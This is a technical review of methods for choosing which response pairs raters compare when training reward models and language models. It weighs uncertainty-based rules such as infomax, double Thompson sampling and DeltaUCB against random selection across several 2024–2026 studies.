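Dwaracherla and colleagues compared the four rules while keeping the language model fixed. Gemini Nano, a small Google model, wrote 100 candidate responses to each prompt from a public dataset of requests for help, and the rule being tested picked two. A simulated rater, which was a reward model built on the much larger Gemini Pro and trained on human comparisons, chose between them. After each batch of 32 prompts, the learner updated its own reward model using the latest 3,200 labels.

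The learner's reward model was a small network with two hidden layers of 128 units that took Gemini Nano's internal features as input. The ensemble had ten of these networks, and using more than about ten brought little further improvement. A penalty for moving away from their random starting parameters kept the networks from becoming too alike.

Dwaracherla and colleagues measured progress on 2,048 new prompts. For each prompt, the learner picked the highest-scoring of 100 Gemini Nano responses, and the simulator gave the probability that a rater would prefer that response to an ordinary one from the same model. The win rate is the average of these probabilities. Passive sampling used 30,000 labels to reach a win rate that double Thompson sampling reached with about a tenth as many. Double Thompson sampling also clearly beat Boltzmann selection, the best of the rules without uncertainty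 estimates, though the paper shows this gap only in graphs.

The tenfold saving therefore has two parts. The first comes from showing raters better responses. The reward model is tested on picking the best of 100 responses, but passive sampling rarely shows raters good ones. On average, only one passive pair in a hundred consists of two responses from the top tenth. Boltzmann selection corrects this using only a point estimate of reward, and it worked best at low temperatures, which concentrate on the highest rewards. The second part, the further saving from Boltzmann selection to double Thompson sampling, comes from using uncertainty.

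The ensemble's advantage probably doesn't come from ten networks predicting single labels better than one. Dwaracherla and colleagues trained both kinds of reward model on 40,000 labels and found similar errors on single labels. The ensemble did much better at joint predictions, which they tested on batches that repeated two randomly drawn comparisons. Running Boltzmann selection on the ensemble's average would have tested the explanation more directly, but they used Boltzmann selection only with a single network.

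Dwaracherla and colleagues also traced one prompt through training to show how uncertainty helps. The simulator preferred one response to another 57.5% of the time. The learner using Boltzmann selection settled on the wrong response, while the learner using double Thompson sampling was wrong for a time but recovered. Its confidence interval had always included the right answer, and they credit the recovery to that. But the prompt came from the test set, so neither learner asked about it. The recovery must have come from labels on other prompts, and a single example can't show that uncertainty made those labels more useful.

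The simulated raters were noisy. When the simulator judged the same pair twice, it gave the same answer about 62% of the time, as would be expected if raters split 74–26. The learner models raters with the same Bradley-Terry formula as the simulator, and that formula wouldn't fit human raters who tire or misread an answer as well.

### When poor questions have a cost

The best selection rule depends on whether it matters that someone has to read the responses. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, distinguish a service that learns from its own users from a developer who pays raters. A service wants both responses in every comparison to be good. Its regret on each question is

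reward of the best response − average reward of the two responses shown

and much of the theory of learning from comparisons consists of bounds on its total. If the average rewards in the example were the true ones, showing a user A and B would cost 0.67, A and C 1.00, and B and C 1.67. Infomax would ask the most expensive question. A developer with paid raters loses nothing by showing them two bad responses and just wants a good model from as few labels as possible.

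Double Thompson sampling was designed for the service, but Dwaracherla and colleagues judged it by the developer's standard. Liu and colleagues argue that this mismatch could lead to worse results. They also report that pure information-seeking isn't the best choice, even when raters are paid.

They also criticise keeping the language model fixed, because this limits what the reward model can learn from labels. If the language model never writes a certain kind of answer, raters never see one, and the reward model has to extrapolate to score it. Their method uses Thompson sampling but updates the language model as labels come in. On a summarisation task with simulated preferences, it needed fewer labels than online training with passive sampling or two other active methods.

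### Training the language model as the labels arrive

Asghari and colleagues (March 2026) also update the language model as they go, and they use infomax to choose the pairs. They trained a nine-billion-parameter version of Gemma, Google's family of open models. Their method repeats the following steps.

1. The current language model writes 16 responses to each of 64 prompts.
2. For each prompt, 100 ensemble heads predict the outcome of every possible pair. There are 120 pairs, and infomax picks the one with the largest variance.
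3. Simulated raters choose a response from each of the 64 selected pairs.
4. The choices update a point-estimate reward model and then each ensemble head.
5. The language model trains on rewards from the updated point estimate.

Each ensemble head adds the outputs of two small networks to the point estimate. One network learns from the labels, and the other has fixed random weights, like those in Osband and colleagues' toy problems. Together the heads increase the parameter count by well under 5%.

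The learner uses the ensemble's uncertainty only to choose which pairs to ask about, so any saving in labels must come from that choice. Each label updates the point estimate exactly as it would without an ensemble, and updates to the heads don't change the shared network. The learner trains the language model greedily, with no bonus or penalty for responses whose reward is uncertain.

A batch of 64 labels produces 256 different training pairs, and raters have seen only a quarter of them. For every labelled prompt, the language model learns from the pair the raters saw and from the highest- and lowest-scoring of the 16 responses, with each pair used in both orders. It then writes 16 responses to each of 64 new prompts that no rater sees, and learns from two pairs per prompt that the point estimate has scored. The extra pairs multiply the effect of each label without any estimate of uncertainty,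 but they also spread the point estimate's mistakes.

Online training of this sort often goes well for a while and then collapses, which Asghari and colleagues call tanking. To counter this, they add a small positive constant, the affirmative nudge, to every training signal. If the two responses in a pair have signals of +0.20 and −0.20, a nudge of 0.05 changes these to +0.25 and −0.15, so the update pushes the better response up more than it pushes the worse one down. This probably helps because lowering the probability of a response raises the probability of everything else the model could write, including nonsense. With the nudge, training on balance reinforces what the model already writes. The nudge has nothing to do with uncertainty, but Asghari and colleagues say they needed it to get the benefit of online training.

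### How much of the tenfold gain comes from uncertainty

They compared four algorithms, using win rate against the model they started from:

- Offline training collects all the labels first, then trains the reward model and the language model.
- Periodic training updates the models at intervals, so later labels concern newer responses.
- Online training updates both models after every batch of labels.
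- Information-directed exploration adds the ensemble and infomax to online training.

The full method needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match offline training on 200,000. This main result combines the effect of online training with that of uncertainty. Online training alone keeps the labels relevant, because raters judge the current model's responses. In offline training, raters judge an earlier model's responses, so the labels become less useful as the language model changes.

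In the win-rate curves, all three alternatives are well above offline training, and information-directed exploration is highest. The Weekly Salt's newsletter review, *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, likewise reports that the periodic and plain online versions help but don't match information-directed exploration. Both online training and the ensemble therefore seem to contribute, but the results section quantifies only their combined effect.

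The contributions of online training and the ensemble multiply to a factor of ten, so the larger one is, the smaller the other must be. If plain online training needed 100,000 labels to match offline training on 200,000, it would account for a factor of two and the ensemble for a factor of five. If it needed 40,000, those factors would be reversed. A developer who already trains online would gain only the ensemble's factor, which must be well below ten if plain online training does much better than offline training.

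Even the gap between the two online methods may not be due entirely to uncertainty. The point estimate in the first three algorithms computes the reward from the language model's features with a single linear layer, while the fourth uses two hidden layers of 1,024 units. Some of the improvement could come from this more flexible reward model, which would work just as well with randomly chosen pairs. To rule that out, Asghari and colleagues would have needed to run the plain online method with the same two hidden layers. The 2024 study gives some reason to think the effect is small, since widening its reward model from 128 to 2,048 units brought no substantial improvement.

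In one of their examples, the prompt asks whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative. The pair of responses with the lowest variance is "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." Infomax avoids pairs like this, because the learner would find out almost nothing about what people want from a choice between them. The pair with the highest variance is "positive" and "Neutral.", which give different answers to the prompt.

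Asghari and colleagues chose these pairs before the ensemble had received any labels. At that stage, the heads' predictions differ because of their random networks, and they differ most on pairs with very different internal features. Infomax therefore starts by picking pairs of dissimilar responses. A simple rule that skipped near-duplicates might save some of the same labels without an ensemble, but none of the four algorithms uses one. The ensemble is more useful later in training, when it can also skip dissimilar pairs whose outcome it has learned to predict.

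### The projection to a thousandfold gain

Asghari and colleagues project that a million labels with their method would match a billion labels with offline training. To get this figure, they fitted a curve of the following form to each method's win rate:

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 (n/a)^(−b)

Here n is the number of labels, a is the number at which the win rate would be 0.5, and b sets how quickly the remaining shortfall from 1 shrinks. Write a₁ and b₁ for the new method, and a₀ and b₀ for offline training. The two methods have the same win rate when

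(n₀/a₀)^(−b₀) = (n₁/a₁)^(−b₁)

Solving for the number of offline labels gives

n₀ = a₀ (n₁/a₁)^ρ, where ρ = b₁/b₀

The gain is the number of offline labels divided by the number of labels the new method needs:

n₀/n₁ = constant × n₁^(ρ − 1)

Under the formula, the gain is therefore a power of the number of labels. If ρ is 1, the two curves have the same shape and the gain stays at ten, but if ρ is greater than 1, the gain grows without limit as labels are added.

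The two published figures determine ρ. When the number of labels rises 50-fold, from 20,000 to a million, the gain rises 100-fold, from 10 to 1,000. So 50^(ρ − 1) = 100, and ρ is about 2.2. An improvement that takes the new method ten times as many labels would therefore take offline training about 150 times as many.

The projection is sensitive to this ratio because it extends so far. The table starts from a tenfold gain at 20,000 labels and shows the gain that different ratios would imply at a million.

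| Ratio of exponents (ρ) | Gain at one million labels | Offline labels needed to match |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10 | 10 million |
| 1.5 | 71 | 71 million |
| 2.0 | 500 | 500 million |
| 2.2 | about 1,000 | about 1 billion |
| 2.5 | about 3,500 | about 3.5 billion |

The new method matched offline training on 200,000 labels using 20,000. A million labels is 50 times that 20,000, and a billion is 5,000 times the 200,000. The exponents describe how fast each curve bends within the range of the data, and small errors in them become very large errors that far beyond it.

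The formula also assumes that both win rates approach 1, which can't happen if there is a limit to how good the model's responses can get. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a response with a 0.99 probability of beating the original model's answer needs a reward 4.6 points higher. On many prompts the original answer is probably too good for any response to have such a lead. If so, the curves flatten below 1, and the number of labels needed to match a given win rate stops following a power law. In the 2024 experiments every curve appeared to level off, which Dwaracherla and colleagues attributed to the limited capacity of their reward model. Their language model was also fixed, so Gemma's win rate may level off at a higher value, but the fitted formula doesn't allow for any leveling off below 1.

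At the other end, the formula gives win rates below 0.5 when n is less than a, and negative ones close to zero labels, although a model that hasn't learned anything yet should tie with the baseline at 0.5. The curve can therefore describe only the later part of training, which leaves less data for estimating the exponents. The tenfold gain was measured in one simulated setting. The thousandfold gain deserves much less weight because it assumes that two fitted curves keep their shape far beyond the measured range.

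### One simulator for both training and testing

In Asghari and colleagues' study, the same simulator supplied the labels and judged the win rates. They built it on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger Google model, and trained it on human preferences. If the simulator has a bias, such as favoring confident answers, a method that learns this bias sooner will score better on the test. The tenfold saving therefore measures how quickly each method learned the simulator's preferences, some of which people may not share. The Weekly Salt similarly finds the evidence strong within the simulator but weaker for real annotators, other mixes of prompts or stronger models.

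Using simulated raters could make infomax in particular look better than it would with human raters. Infomax selects pairs with a large variance, meaning that the ensemble's members disagree about them, and people may often find these pairs hard to judge. Human raters might then make more mistakes on the selected pairs than on random ones, which would make each label less useful. The simulator makes only the errors that the Bradley-Terry formula prescribes, with no extra ones on pairs that people would find confusing, so the experiment can't detect this problem.

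Online training is also harder to organise when people provide the labels. At 64 labels a batch, collecting 20,000 labels takes about 310 rounds, and the models can't update until the raters finish each round. A developer training offline can send out all 200,000 comparisons at once. Where delay is expensive, using a tenth as many labels could reduce the total cost by considerably less than a factor of ten.

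Outside groups can't reproduce the experiment exactly, because Google hasn't released the weights of Gemini 1.5 Pro. They could build a different simulator or use human raters. Either would be a more informative test than an exact copy, because it would show whether the saving depends on this simulator.

### Why infomax faded in 2024 but worked in 2026

In the 2024 study, infomax did very well at first but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling. Dwaracherla and colleagues tentatively suggest that infomax kept seeking information whether or not that information helped find good responses. Two years later, the most label-efficient of Asghari and colleagues' algorithms used infomax as its selection rule.

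The two results are compatible. None of the four algorithms in the 2026 study used double Thompson sampling, which might have outperformed infomax again. Several differences between the experiments could explain why infomax became more useful, though these explanations are inferred from the designs.

The most plausible explanation is a difference in the candidate responses. In 2024 the language model stayed the same, so infomax kept choosing from the same mixture of good and bad responses. It could keep choosing questions that reduced uncertainty about the bad ones, even though the test depended on ranking the best. In 2026 the language model moved towards responses with higher rewards, so infomax had fewer bad responses to choose from. On-policy training may therefore focus infomax's questions on good responses, as double Thompson sampling does by choosing responses that are likely to be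 the best.

The number of candidates may have mattered too. A set of 100 responses has 4,950 possible pairs, compared with 120 for a set of 16. A rule that always takes the most extreme of 4,950 pairs is more likely to pick odd responses on which the ensemble is unreliable. The ensemble also grew from 10 members to 100, which gives a steadier estimate of the variance.

Another possible cause is that the learner discarded older labels. In 2024 it trained only on the latest 3,200 labels, so if infomax later chose questions about poor responses, the earlier labels on good responses would have dropped out of the data. Running both rules with a fixed and with an updated language model, while keeping everything else the same, could separate these explanations.

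*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) independently compares infomax and double Thompson sampling, though it is not a replication. The responses come from a pool of 30 open models that doesn't change during labelling, and a large language model judges them. Two new rules, which select pairs with a large predicted difference in quality, did better than both infomax and double Thompson sampling. One of them, DeltaUCB, picks the pair in which one response could beat the other by the most, under optimistic assumptions about both rewards.

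This is some evidence that infomax isn't the best choice with a fixed pool, but their infomax rule differs from the one in the DeepMind studies. Theirs gives each response its own range of plausible rewards and picks the pair whose predicted probability has the widest range. In the three-response example, with ranges of one standard deviation either side of the average, the probability that A beats B runs from 0.33 to 0.97, which is wider than the range for A and C, from 0.44 to 0.99. Yet the ensemble members largely agree about A and B, because members that give A a higher reward tend to give B a higher reward too. Separate ranges leave out this correlation, so the rule can rate a pair as uncertain even when the members largely agree about it.

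Most of these rules favor pairs like A and C in the example, where one response is probably much better but might be worse. DeltaUCB also picks A and C. The rules differ more in what they select once such pairs run out, but online training may make that difference less important because the improving model keeps producing new responses. These new responses also make passive sampling a stronger competitor, which is why *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tests active selection against random pairs in online DPO, a method that trains the language model directly on comparisons.

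## Tests of uncertainty-based selection against random selection

Random selection is the natural control for any method that chooses its own questions, because it takes almost no effort and needs no estimate of uncertainty. In the early test of infomax in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, the rule helped in some control tasks but not in others. Three studies from 2026 compared newer methods with random selection. Their results range from no gain to better performance with 10,000 pairs chosen by the method than with 60,000 chosen at random.

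### Random and active selection in online DPO

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It defines a response's reward as β × log(probability under the trained model / probability under a frozen copy of the model from before training). Training adjusts the model so that the Bradley-Terry formula, applied to these implicit rewards, predicts the labels. Suppose β is 1 and training has made response A four times as probable as before and response B half as probable. The reward difference is then log 8, or about 2.1, and the formula gives A a 0.89 probability of being preferred.

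*Random Is Hard to Beat* compares random and active selection in online DPO, where the current model writes the responses that the judge compares. It covers four open models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters (Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B). Each model first learned to imitate good responses, then trained for 625 steps using 10,000 examples from one of three sets of prompts: one testing harmlessness, one testing helpfulness, and one containing general instructions. Random and active runs used the same number of labels.

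The judges were all AI models rather than people: a weak reward model (DeBERTa), a strong one (Skywork), one built for safety (Beaver) and three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5. In each run, the same judge supplied the labels and then determined the trained model's win rate against its starting version. Average accuracy on seven standard question-answering tests was also used to check for damage to the model's general ability.

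The study reports 27 combinations of model, judge and prompt set, with three runs of each method. Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 combinations and active selection in 10. Many of the differences were smaller than the variation between runs. Random selection had the higher average in all six combinations with a GPT-5 judge.

| Model and prompts | Judge | Win rate, random | Win rate, active |
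|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, harmlessness | GPT-5 mini | 0.851 | 0.664 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, harmlessness | GPT-5 mini | 0.855 | 0.785 |
| Gemma-2B, harmlessness | GPT-5 mini | 0.685 | 0.651 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, general instructions | GPT-5 | 0.547 | 0.490 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, general instructions | GPT-5 mini | 0.581 | 0.516 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, general instructions | GPT-5 nano | 0.534 | 0.491 |

The difference in the first row is more than ten times the standard deviation between runs. In the last three rows, active selection left the model about as good as it was before training. The paper describes the improvement from active selection over random selection as negligible, but active selection did worse than random selection with the paper's best judges.

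Active selection was also slow. A cycle of choosing pairs and updating the model took 181 seconds, 20.2 times as long as the 9 seconds with random selection, because active selection has to write and score extra candidates. This is a strong objection when the judge is a program that answers almost at once, but it would matter much less with human raters. Gleave and Irving estimate that a human comparison takes five minutes, which is longer than the extra 172 seconds, and each cycle covers a whole batch of comparisons.

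Active selection looked steadier for Gemma-2B on the harmlessness prompts. With Beaver as the judge, random selection lowered the model's accuracy on the seven tests by an average of 9.6 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 15.9, while active selection hardly changed it. With DeBERTa, the average loss was 12.4 points for random selection and 0.4 for active selection. The large standard deviations suggest that some runs collapsed. The Beaver figures for random selection, for example, fit two runs that lost almost nothing and one that lost around 30 points. In one collapse with Beaver as the judge, Gemma ended up giving empty responses to all 16 sample prompts, but its win rate under Beaver was still above 0.70.

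*Random Is Hard to Beat* suggests that active selection may reduce variance where training is unstable. But each method was run only three times, so one collapsed run can determine which looks better, and the results on general instructions don't show the same pattern. With DeBERTa as the judge, Llama-3.2-3B lost 9.4 points on average under active selection and gained 1.1 under random selection. With Skywork as the judge, Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-2B lost more than 9 points under both. If active selection prevents collapses, it seems to do so only on some prompts.

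### What that selection rule measured

The active method in these experiments first ranks prompts by the entropy of the language model's responses and keeps those with the highest entropy. It estimates entropy as the average of −log(probability) over the responses the model wrote. From the prompts it keeps, it then selects the response pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward.

Entropy of this kind measures how many different things the model might write. A request for a poem has high entropy because the model could write many different poems, even if the learner already knows what kind raters like. If a question always gets the same two-sentence answer, its entropy is low, even if the learner doesn't know whether raters want a longer one. The estimate also adds up over every word, so prompts with long answers tend to rank higher whatever the learner knows about raters' preferences.

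The second step favours pairs whose outcome the model already predicts with confidence. With an implicit reward difference of 3, the predicted probability is 0.95. If that prediction is calibrated, 19 labels in 20 will confirm it, and each of those will have a weight of only 0.05 in the model's update. With a difference of 0, every label has a weight of 0.5. The large-difference pair is therefore valuable mainly when the model is confidently wrong. We can't tell from a single language model when that is likely, because its implicit reward is a point estimate.

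The study therefore doesn't test epistemic uncertainty about reward, and it doesn't show whether ensemble disagreement would have beaten random selection on the same candidates. The Google DeepMind results with on-policy responses suggest it might have. The paper lists its use of a single active method and the size of its models as limitations.

The paper's explanation is that active selection of pairs adds little because on-policy responses are already informative and pre-trained models need little steering. This is plausible, but every run used on-policy responses and a pre-trained model, so the experiments didn't include a case where active selection should have done better.

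### Choosing from a pool of 30 models

Melikidze and colleagues use epistemic uncertainty about reward, which they estimate with an epistemic neural network, an ensemble of 20 small output heads attached to a frozen reward model with four billion parameters. For each of about 60,000 prompts, a selection rule picks two of 30 candidate responses. A large Qwen model scores both for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following, and the response with the higher average becomes the preferred one. The heads learn from the accumulated labels after every 64 prompts.

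To test each resulting dataset, they used it to train an eight-billion-parameter language model with DPO and, separately, a new reward model. The table shows the improvement over the starting model on four language-model benchmarks (mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and general chat) and on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. The last column gives the average difference between the judge's scores for the two responses, on a scale from 1 to 5.

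| Selection rule | Language model after DPO | Reward model | Quality gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.046 | +0.278 | 0.96 |
| Infomax | +0.016 | +0.297 | 0.51 |
| Double Thompson sampling | +0.023 | +0.224 | 0.27 |
| DeltaUCB | +0.120 | +0.339 | 2.59 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | +0.127 | +0.312 | 2.78 |
| Best and worst of all 30, as scored by the judge | +0.111 | +0.318 | 3.32 |
| Always a large and a small Qwen model | +0.137 | +0.100 | 1.63 |

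Double reversed Thompson sampling draws one plausible set of rewards and takes the best response, then draws another set and takes the worst. DPO on pairs chosen by this method or by DeltaUCB improved the language model more than twice as much as DPO on random pairs. Language models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 of the pairs these methods chose also did better than models trained on 60,000 random pairs.

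Infomax and double Thompson sampling used the same kind of ensemble, but after DPO both did worse than random selection. Double Thompson sampling found excellent responses but compared them with others that were nearly as good. Infomax often chose responses from small, older models, whose erratic quality kept the ensemble uncertain. Neither method produced the clear contrasts between good and bad responses that DPO seems to learn from most easily.

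It is doubtful how much the two successful rules owe to uncertainty. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the highest value of

predicted reward gap + β × (uncertainty about the first response + uncertainty about the second)

β sets the weight on uncertainty. Setting it to 0 would give a greedy rule that takes the responses with the highest and lowest predicted rewards. Melikidze and colleagues tested only β values of 1 and 2, so their results don't separate the benefit of uncertainty from the benefit of a large gap in predicted reward.

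The last two rows of the table suggest that the gap accounts for most of the improvement, at least for DPO. Pairing the best and worst of all 30 responses uses no uncertainty estimate, though the judge has to score all 30. Pairing a large Qwen model's answer with a small one's gave the best result after DPO. This method assumes that the large model's answer is better, so it needs neither an ensemble nor a judge. It did badly for reward models, which Melikidze and colleagues attribute to its lack of variety. Uncertainty may still help DeltaUCB find large gaps with only two scored responses per prompt instead of 30.

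The size of the advantage also depends on the training method. IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO, learn from the same comparisons with different formulas.

| | DPO | IPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.046 | +0.123 | +0.166 |
| Infomax | +0.016 | −0.264 | +0.013 |
| DeltaUCB | +0.120 | +0.126 | +0.175 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | +0.127 | +0.158 | +0.181 |

With SimPO, the best active rule beat random selection by only 0.015, which equals the standard deviation between repeated SimPO runs. Random selection with SimPO also beat every active rule with DPO. On the full set of prompts, switching from DPO to SimPO improved results more than actively choosing the pairs did, although the two successful rules came close to their best results with far fewer labels.

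Two details of the design favour the active rules. The rules use an ensemble built on a reward model already trained on other preference data, which random selection doesn't use, so those earlier labels may account for part of the rules' saving. Melikidze and colleagues also tuned each active rule's settings on the benchmarks they report, while random selection had no such settings to tune.

In five repeat runs, the DPO gains were slightly smaller, at 0.101 for DeltaUCB and 0.114 for double reversed Thompson sampling, but still well above random selection's. The reward-model gains fell to 0.282 and 0.277, about the same as random selection's 0.278. The repeats may have used the settings tuned for DPO, but the two methods' advantage over random selection still looks less certain for reward models than for DPO.

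### Five ways of tracking uncertainty on control tasks

Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, used far fewer labels. Their learner started with eight labels and then received answers to 60 questions, each comparing two short clips of simulated behaviour. The 12 tasks included making robots run, twirling a pen in a hand and moving a ball through a maze. Simulated users chose between the clips according to the Bradley-Terry formula and preferred the worse one about 5% to 15% of the time.

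The paper's own method, PreferenceEKF, extends the Kalman filter to neural networks. A full covariance matrix would be too large, so the method tracks uncertainty in only 200 directions in which the parameters can move together. The filter can produce any number of plausible reward models by drawing points from this smaller space and converting each into a full set of parameters.

Four other methods represented uncertainty in different ways:

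- The ensemble trained five separate networks.
- Dropout switched off random parts of one network and treated each pattern as a different reward model.
- The Laplace approximation fitted a bell curve around a trained network's parameters.
- Last-layer Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) drew many plausible versions of the network's final layer.

All five chose questions by information gain, measured in bits:

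information gain = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the individual predictions

Entropy is 1 bit for a prediction of 0.5 and 0 for a prediction of 0 or 1. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, the information gain is 0.59 bits for B and C, 0.42 for A and C, and 0.02 for A and B. Information gain therefore ranks these pairs in the same order as infomax, and both give the coin-toss pair a value of 0.

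Zhou and Biyik also ran each method with randomly chosen questions. They scored every run by the probability its reward model assigned to 3,000 held-out labels, averaged over the course of learning. They ran each version with 12 random seeds.

| Method | Active score minus random score | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | +0.12 | below 0.001 |
| Laplace approximation | +0.04 | 0.011 |
| Last-layer MCMC | +0.03 | below 0.001 |
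| PreferenceEKF | +0.01 | 0.077 |
| Dropout | −0.02 | 0.825 |

Choosing questions actively rather than at random clearly helped three of the five methods. The exceptions were dropout and PreferenceEKF. Zhou and Biyik conclude that the active version of PreferenceEKF performs about as well as the random version.

PreferenceEKF still did well overall. Its active version scored 0.05 higher than the active ensemble but only 0.01 higher than its own random version, so PreferenceEKF with random questions beat the ensemble with actively chosen ones by about 0.04. How the learner used each label mattered more here than which labels it asked for, whereas Losey and O'Malley's simulation suggested the reverse for corrections.

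Uncertainty-weighted updates can't explain all of that lead, because PreferenceEKF often scored much higher than the other methods before the first query. Zhou and Biyik suggest that the others overfitted the eight starting labels, while PreferenceEKF used those labels only to find its 200 directions. The score averages over the whole course of learning, so it includes this early lead.

The rule for choosing questions mattered too. Zhou and Biyik also tried picking the pair with the most disagreement about the label and the pair with the highest entropy in the average prediction. With either rule, the active versions of PreferenceEKF and last-layer MCMC failed to beat their random versions. The entropy rule would choose a coin-toss pair ahead of any other, because such a pair has the maximum entropy of 1 bit. A learner can therefore represent its epistemic uncertainty well and still waste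 labels by ranking questions on total uncertainty.

Zhou and Biyik also measured calibration, on a single walking task with three runs per method. PreferenceEKF had the lowest ECE and the second-best Brier score, behind the active ensemble. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Unlike ECE, it also improves when a model separates easy comparisons from hard ones. In diagrams that pool all 12 tasks, PreferenceEKF and last-layer MCMC were the best calibrated.

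PreferenceEKF was the best calibrated by ECE but gained almost nothing from choosing questions, while the ensemble gained the most. One likely reason is that both measures test only marginal predictions, while information gain depends on how the plausible reward models differ. Zhou and Biyik leave a test of joint predictions to future work.

Active selection added little to PreferenceEKF's running time because the clips already existed and the reward model was small. The method took 12.1 minutes with chosen questions and 9.9 with random ones. The 20-fold overhead in online DPO comes largely from having a language model write and score extra candidates, so it doesn't apply to choosing questions in general.

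### Why the results differ

The three studies differ in so many ways that no single factor explains their results.

| | *Random Is Hard to Beat* | Melikidze and colleagues | Zhou and Biyik |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty measured | Entropy of the language model's responses | Spread of 20 reward heads | Differences between plausible reward models, by five methods |
| Candidates | Responses from one model | Responses from 30 models | 150,000 pairs of recorded clips |
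| Random baseline on-policy? | Yes | No | No |
| Labels | Six automated judges of varying quality | One automated judge | Simulated users with 5–15% mistakes |
| Measure of success | Language model's win rate and general ability | Benchmarks for language models and reward models | Reward model's fit to new labels |
| Active compared with random | No consistent gain | Large gains or losses, depending on the rule | Gains for three methods out of five |

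The variety of the candidate responses probably explains much of the contrast between the first two columns. The rule in online DPO and DeltaUCB both select pairs with a large predicted difference in reward, but the first brought no consistent gain and the second more than doubled the improvement from DPO. Responses from a single model tend to be similar in quality, so few pairs have a large gap, whereas many do when the responses come from a pool of models ranging from half a billion to 671 billion parameters.

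Melikidze and colleagues tested this by restricting their pool of models. Double reversed Thompson sampling improved the language model by 0.112 with all 30 models, 0.090 with the five largest and five smallest, and 0.017 with only the 15 largest. That last improvement was smaller than the 0.046 from random selection with the full pool. A developer who samples from one strong model is in a situation closer to the pool of the 15 largest models than to the full pool.

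On-policy responses also strengthen the random baseline, because random pairs are then drawn from the model as it improves. None of the three studies tested the same active selection rule on both a fixed pool of responses and responses from an updated model, so the size of this effect is unknown.

Whether a selection rule beats random selection can depend on what is measured. Melikidze and colleagues repeated their experiment with four collections of prompts. After DPO, infomax did worse than random selection on all four, but its reward models scored higher than those trained on random selections on three of them. One possible reason is that a reward model needs close comparisons to learn fine distinctions, while DPO is more easily harmed by the wrong labels they produce, each of which trains the model towards the worse response. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a rater picks the worse response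 38% of the time when the reward difference is 0.5 and 5% when it is 3.

A more accurate reward model doesn't always produce better behaviour. Zhou and Biyik used their reward models and recorded data to train policies, the rules by which a simulated robot acts. The reward models differed clearly in how well they predicted labels, but the policies all performed about equally well, matching or falling slightly below a policy trained on the true reward. Reaching the same accuracy with fewer labels may therefore not help if a less accurate reward model would have been good enough.

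Asking in batches can also waste labels on redundant questions. A learner that chooses 64 questions at once by their individual uncertainty may fill the batch with versions of the same question. Zhou and Biyik's learner avoids this by updating after every label. Melikidze and colleagues limit it by taking one pair from each prompt, but they label every prompt in the collection, including those that resemble earlier ones.

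Human labels are the hardest case for active selection. Zhou and Biyik also tested the five methods with crowdsourced labels on the same 12 tasks, and none did better with chosen questions than with random ones. Gleave and Irving's experiment with human labels had the same outcome. None of Zhou and Biyik's methods predicted the crowd's labels well, and they suggest that the raters' preferences differed too much for one reward function to fit. Individual raters may also have made mistakes that the Bradley-Terry formula doesn't describe. Repeating the test with all the labels from one person would help separate the two explanations.

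## When theory says a best guess is enough

In these experiments, choosing questions by uncertainty only sometimes reduced the number of labels needed. Theorists have studied the narrower problem of how fast a learner's losses add up if it always acts on its current point estimate. In some simple problems, such a learner can fail permanently. But in a setting close to how developers train language models, the bound on its losses grows as slowly as the bounds for methods that track uncertainty.

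### How a greedy learner gets stuck

Suppose a service gives each user either a short answer or a long one, and the user marks it as good or bad. Users like 60% of the short answers and 70% of the long ones, but the service doesn't know this. Its regret after T users is the total reward it has lost by not always giving the better kind of answer:

regret(T) = sum over the first T users of (reward of the best option − reward of the option chosen)

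Each short answer adds 0.1 to the regret, and each long answer adds nothing. A service that gives only short answers has a regret of 1,000 after 10,000 users, and its regret keeps growing in proportion to T. If regret grows with √T or log T instead, the average loss per user shrinks towards zero.

A greedy service gives each kind of answer once, then always gives the kind with the higher average rating. Suppose the first user likes the short answer and the second dislikes the long one, so the averages are 1 and 0. The average for short answers will drift down to about 0.6 but can never reach 0, so the service never gives another long answer, and more data doesn't help because all of it concerns short answers. This start has a probability of 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, so expected regret grows by at least 0.018 per user for as long as the service runs.

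Pricing has the same problem. Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, cite proofs that a seller who always charges the price that currently looks best can settle permanently on a wrong price.

Comparisons make this trap easier to avoid, since one choice between a short answer and a long one is evidence about both. A greedy learner can still get stuck if it writes both responses itself and stops producing one kind of answer.

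### What optimism and Thompson sampling need to know

An optimistic learner adds c × √(log t / n) to each option's average rating and picks the option with the highest total. Here t counts users, including the current one, and n counts how often the learner has tried the option. Misra and colleagues' selection rule subtracted the same term from average edit costs. Suppose c is 1, short answers have pleased three users out of five, and the only long answer was a failure. For the seventh user, short answers score 0.6 + 0.62 = 1.22 and long answers score 0 + 1.39 = 1.39, so the service tries a long answer again.

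Thompson sampling draws a plausible success rate for each option and picks the option with the higher draw. If every rate from 0 to 1 is initially equally likely, the service has a one-in-six chance of giving the third user a long answer after the unlucky start. Even after 100 short answers with 60 successes, and no more long answers, the chance of trying a long one would still be about 16%, because a single failure is little evidence of the true rate.

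An optimistic learner needs an upper bound for each option that very likely exceeds the option's true reward. If the bounds are too low, the learner can get stuck again, and if they are too high, it wastes time on poor options. In this example, a count for each option is enough to set the bounds. With a reward model, the learner has to consider every reward function that fits the labels reasonably well, which is usually impractical beyond simple models.

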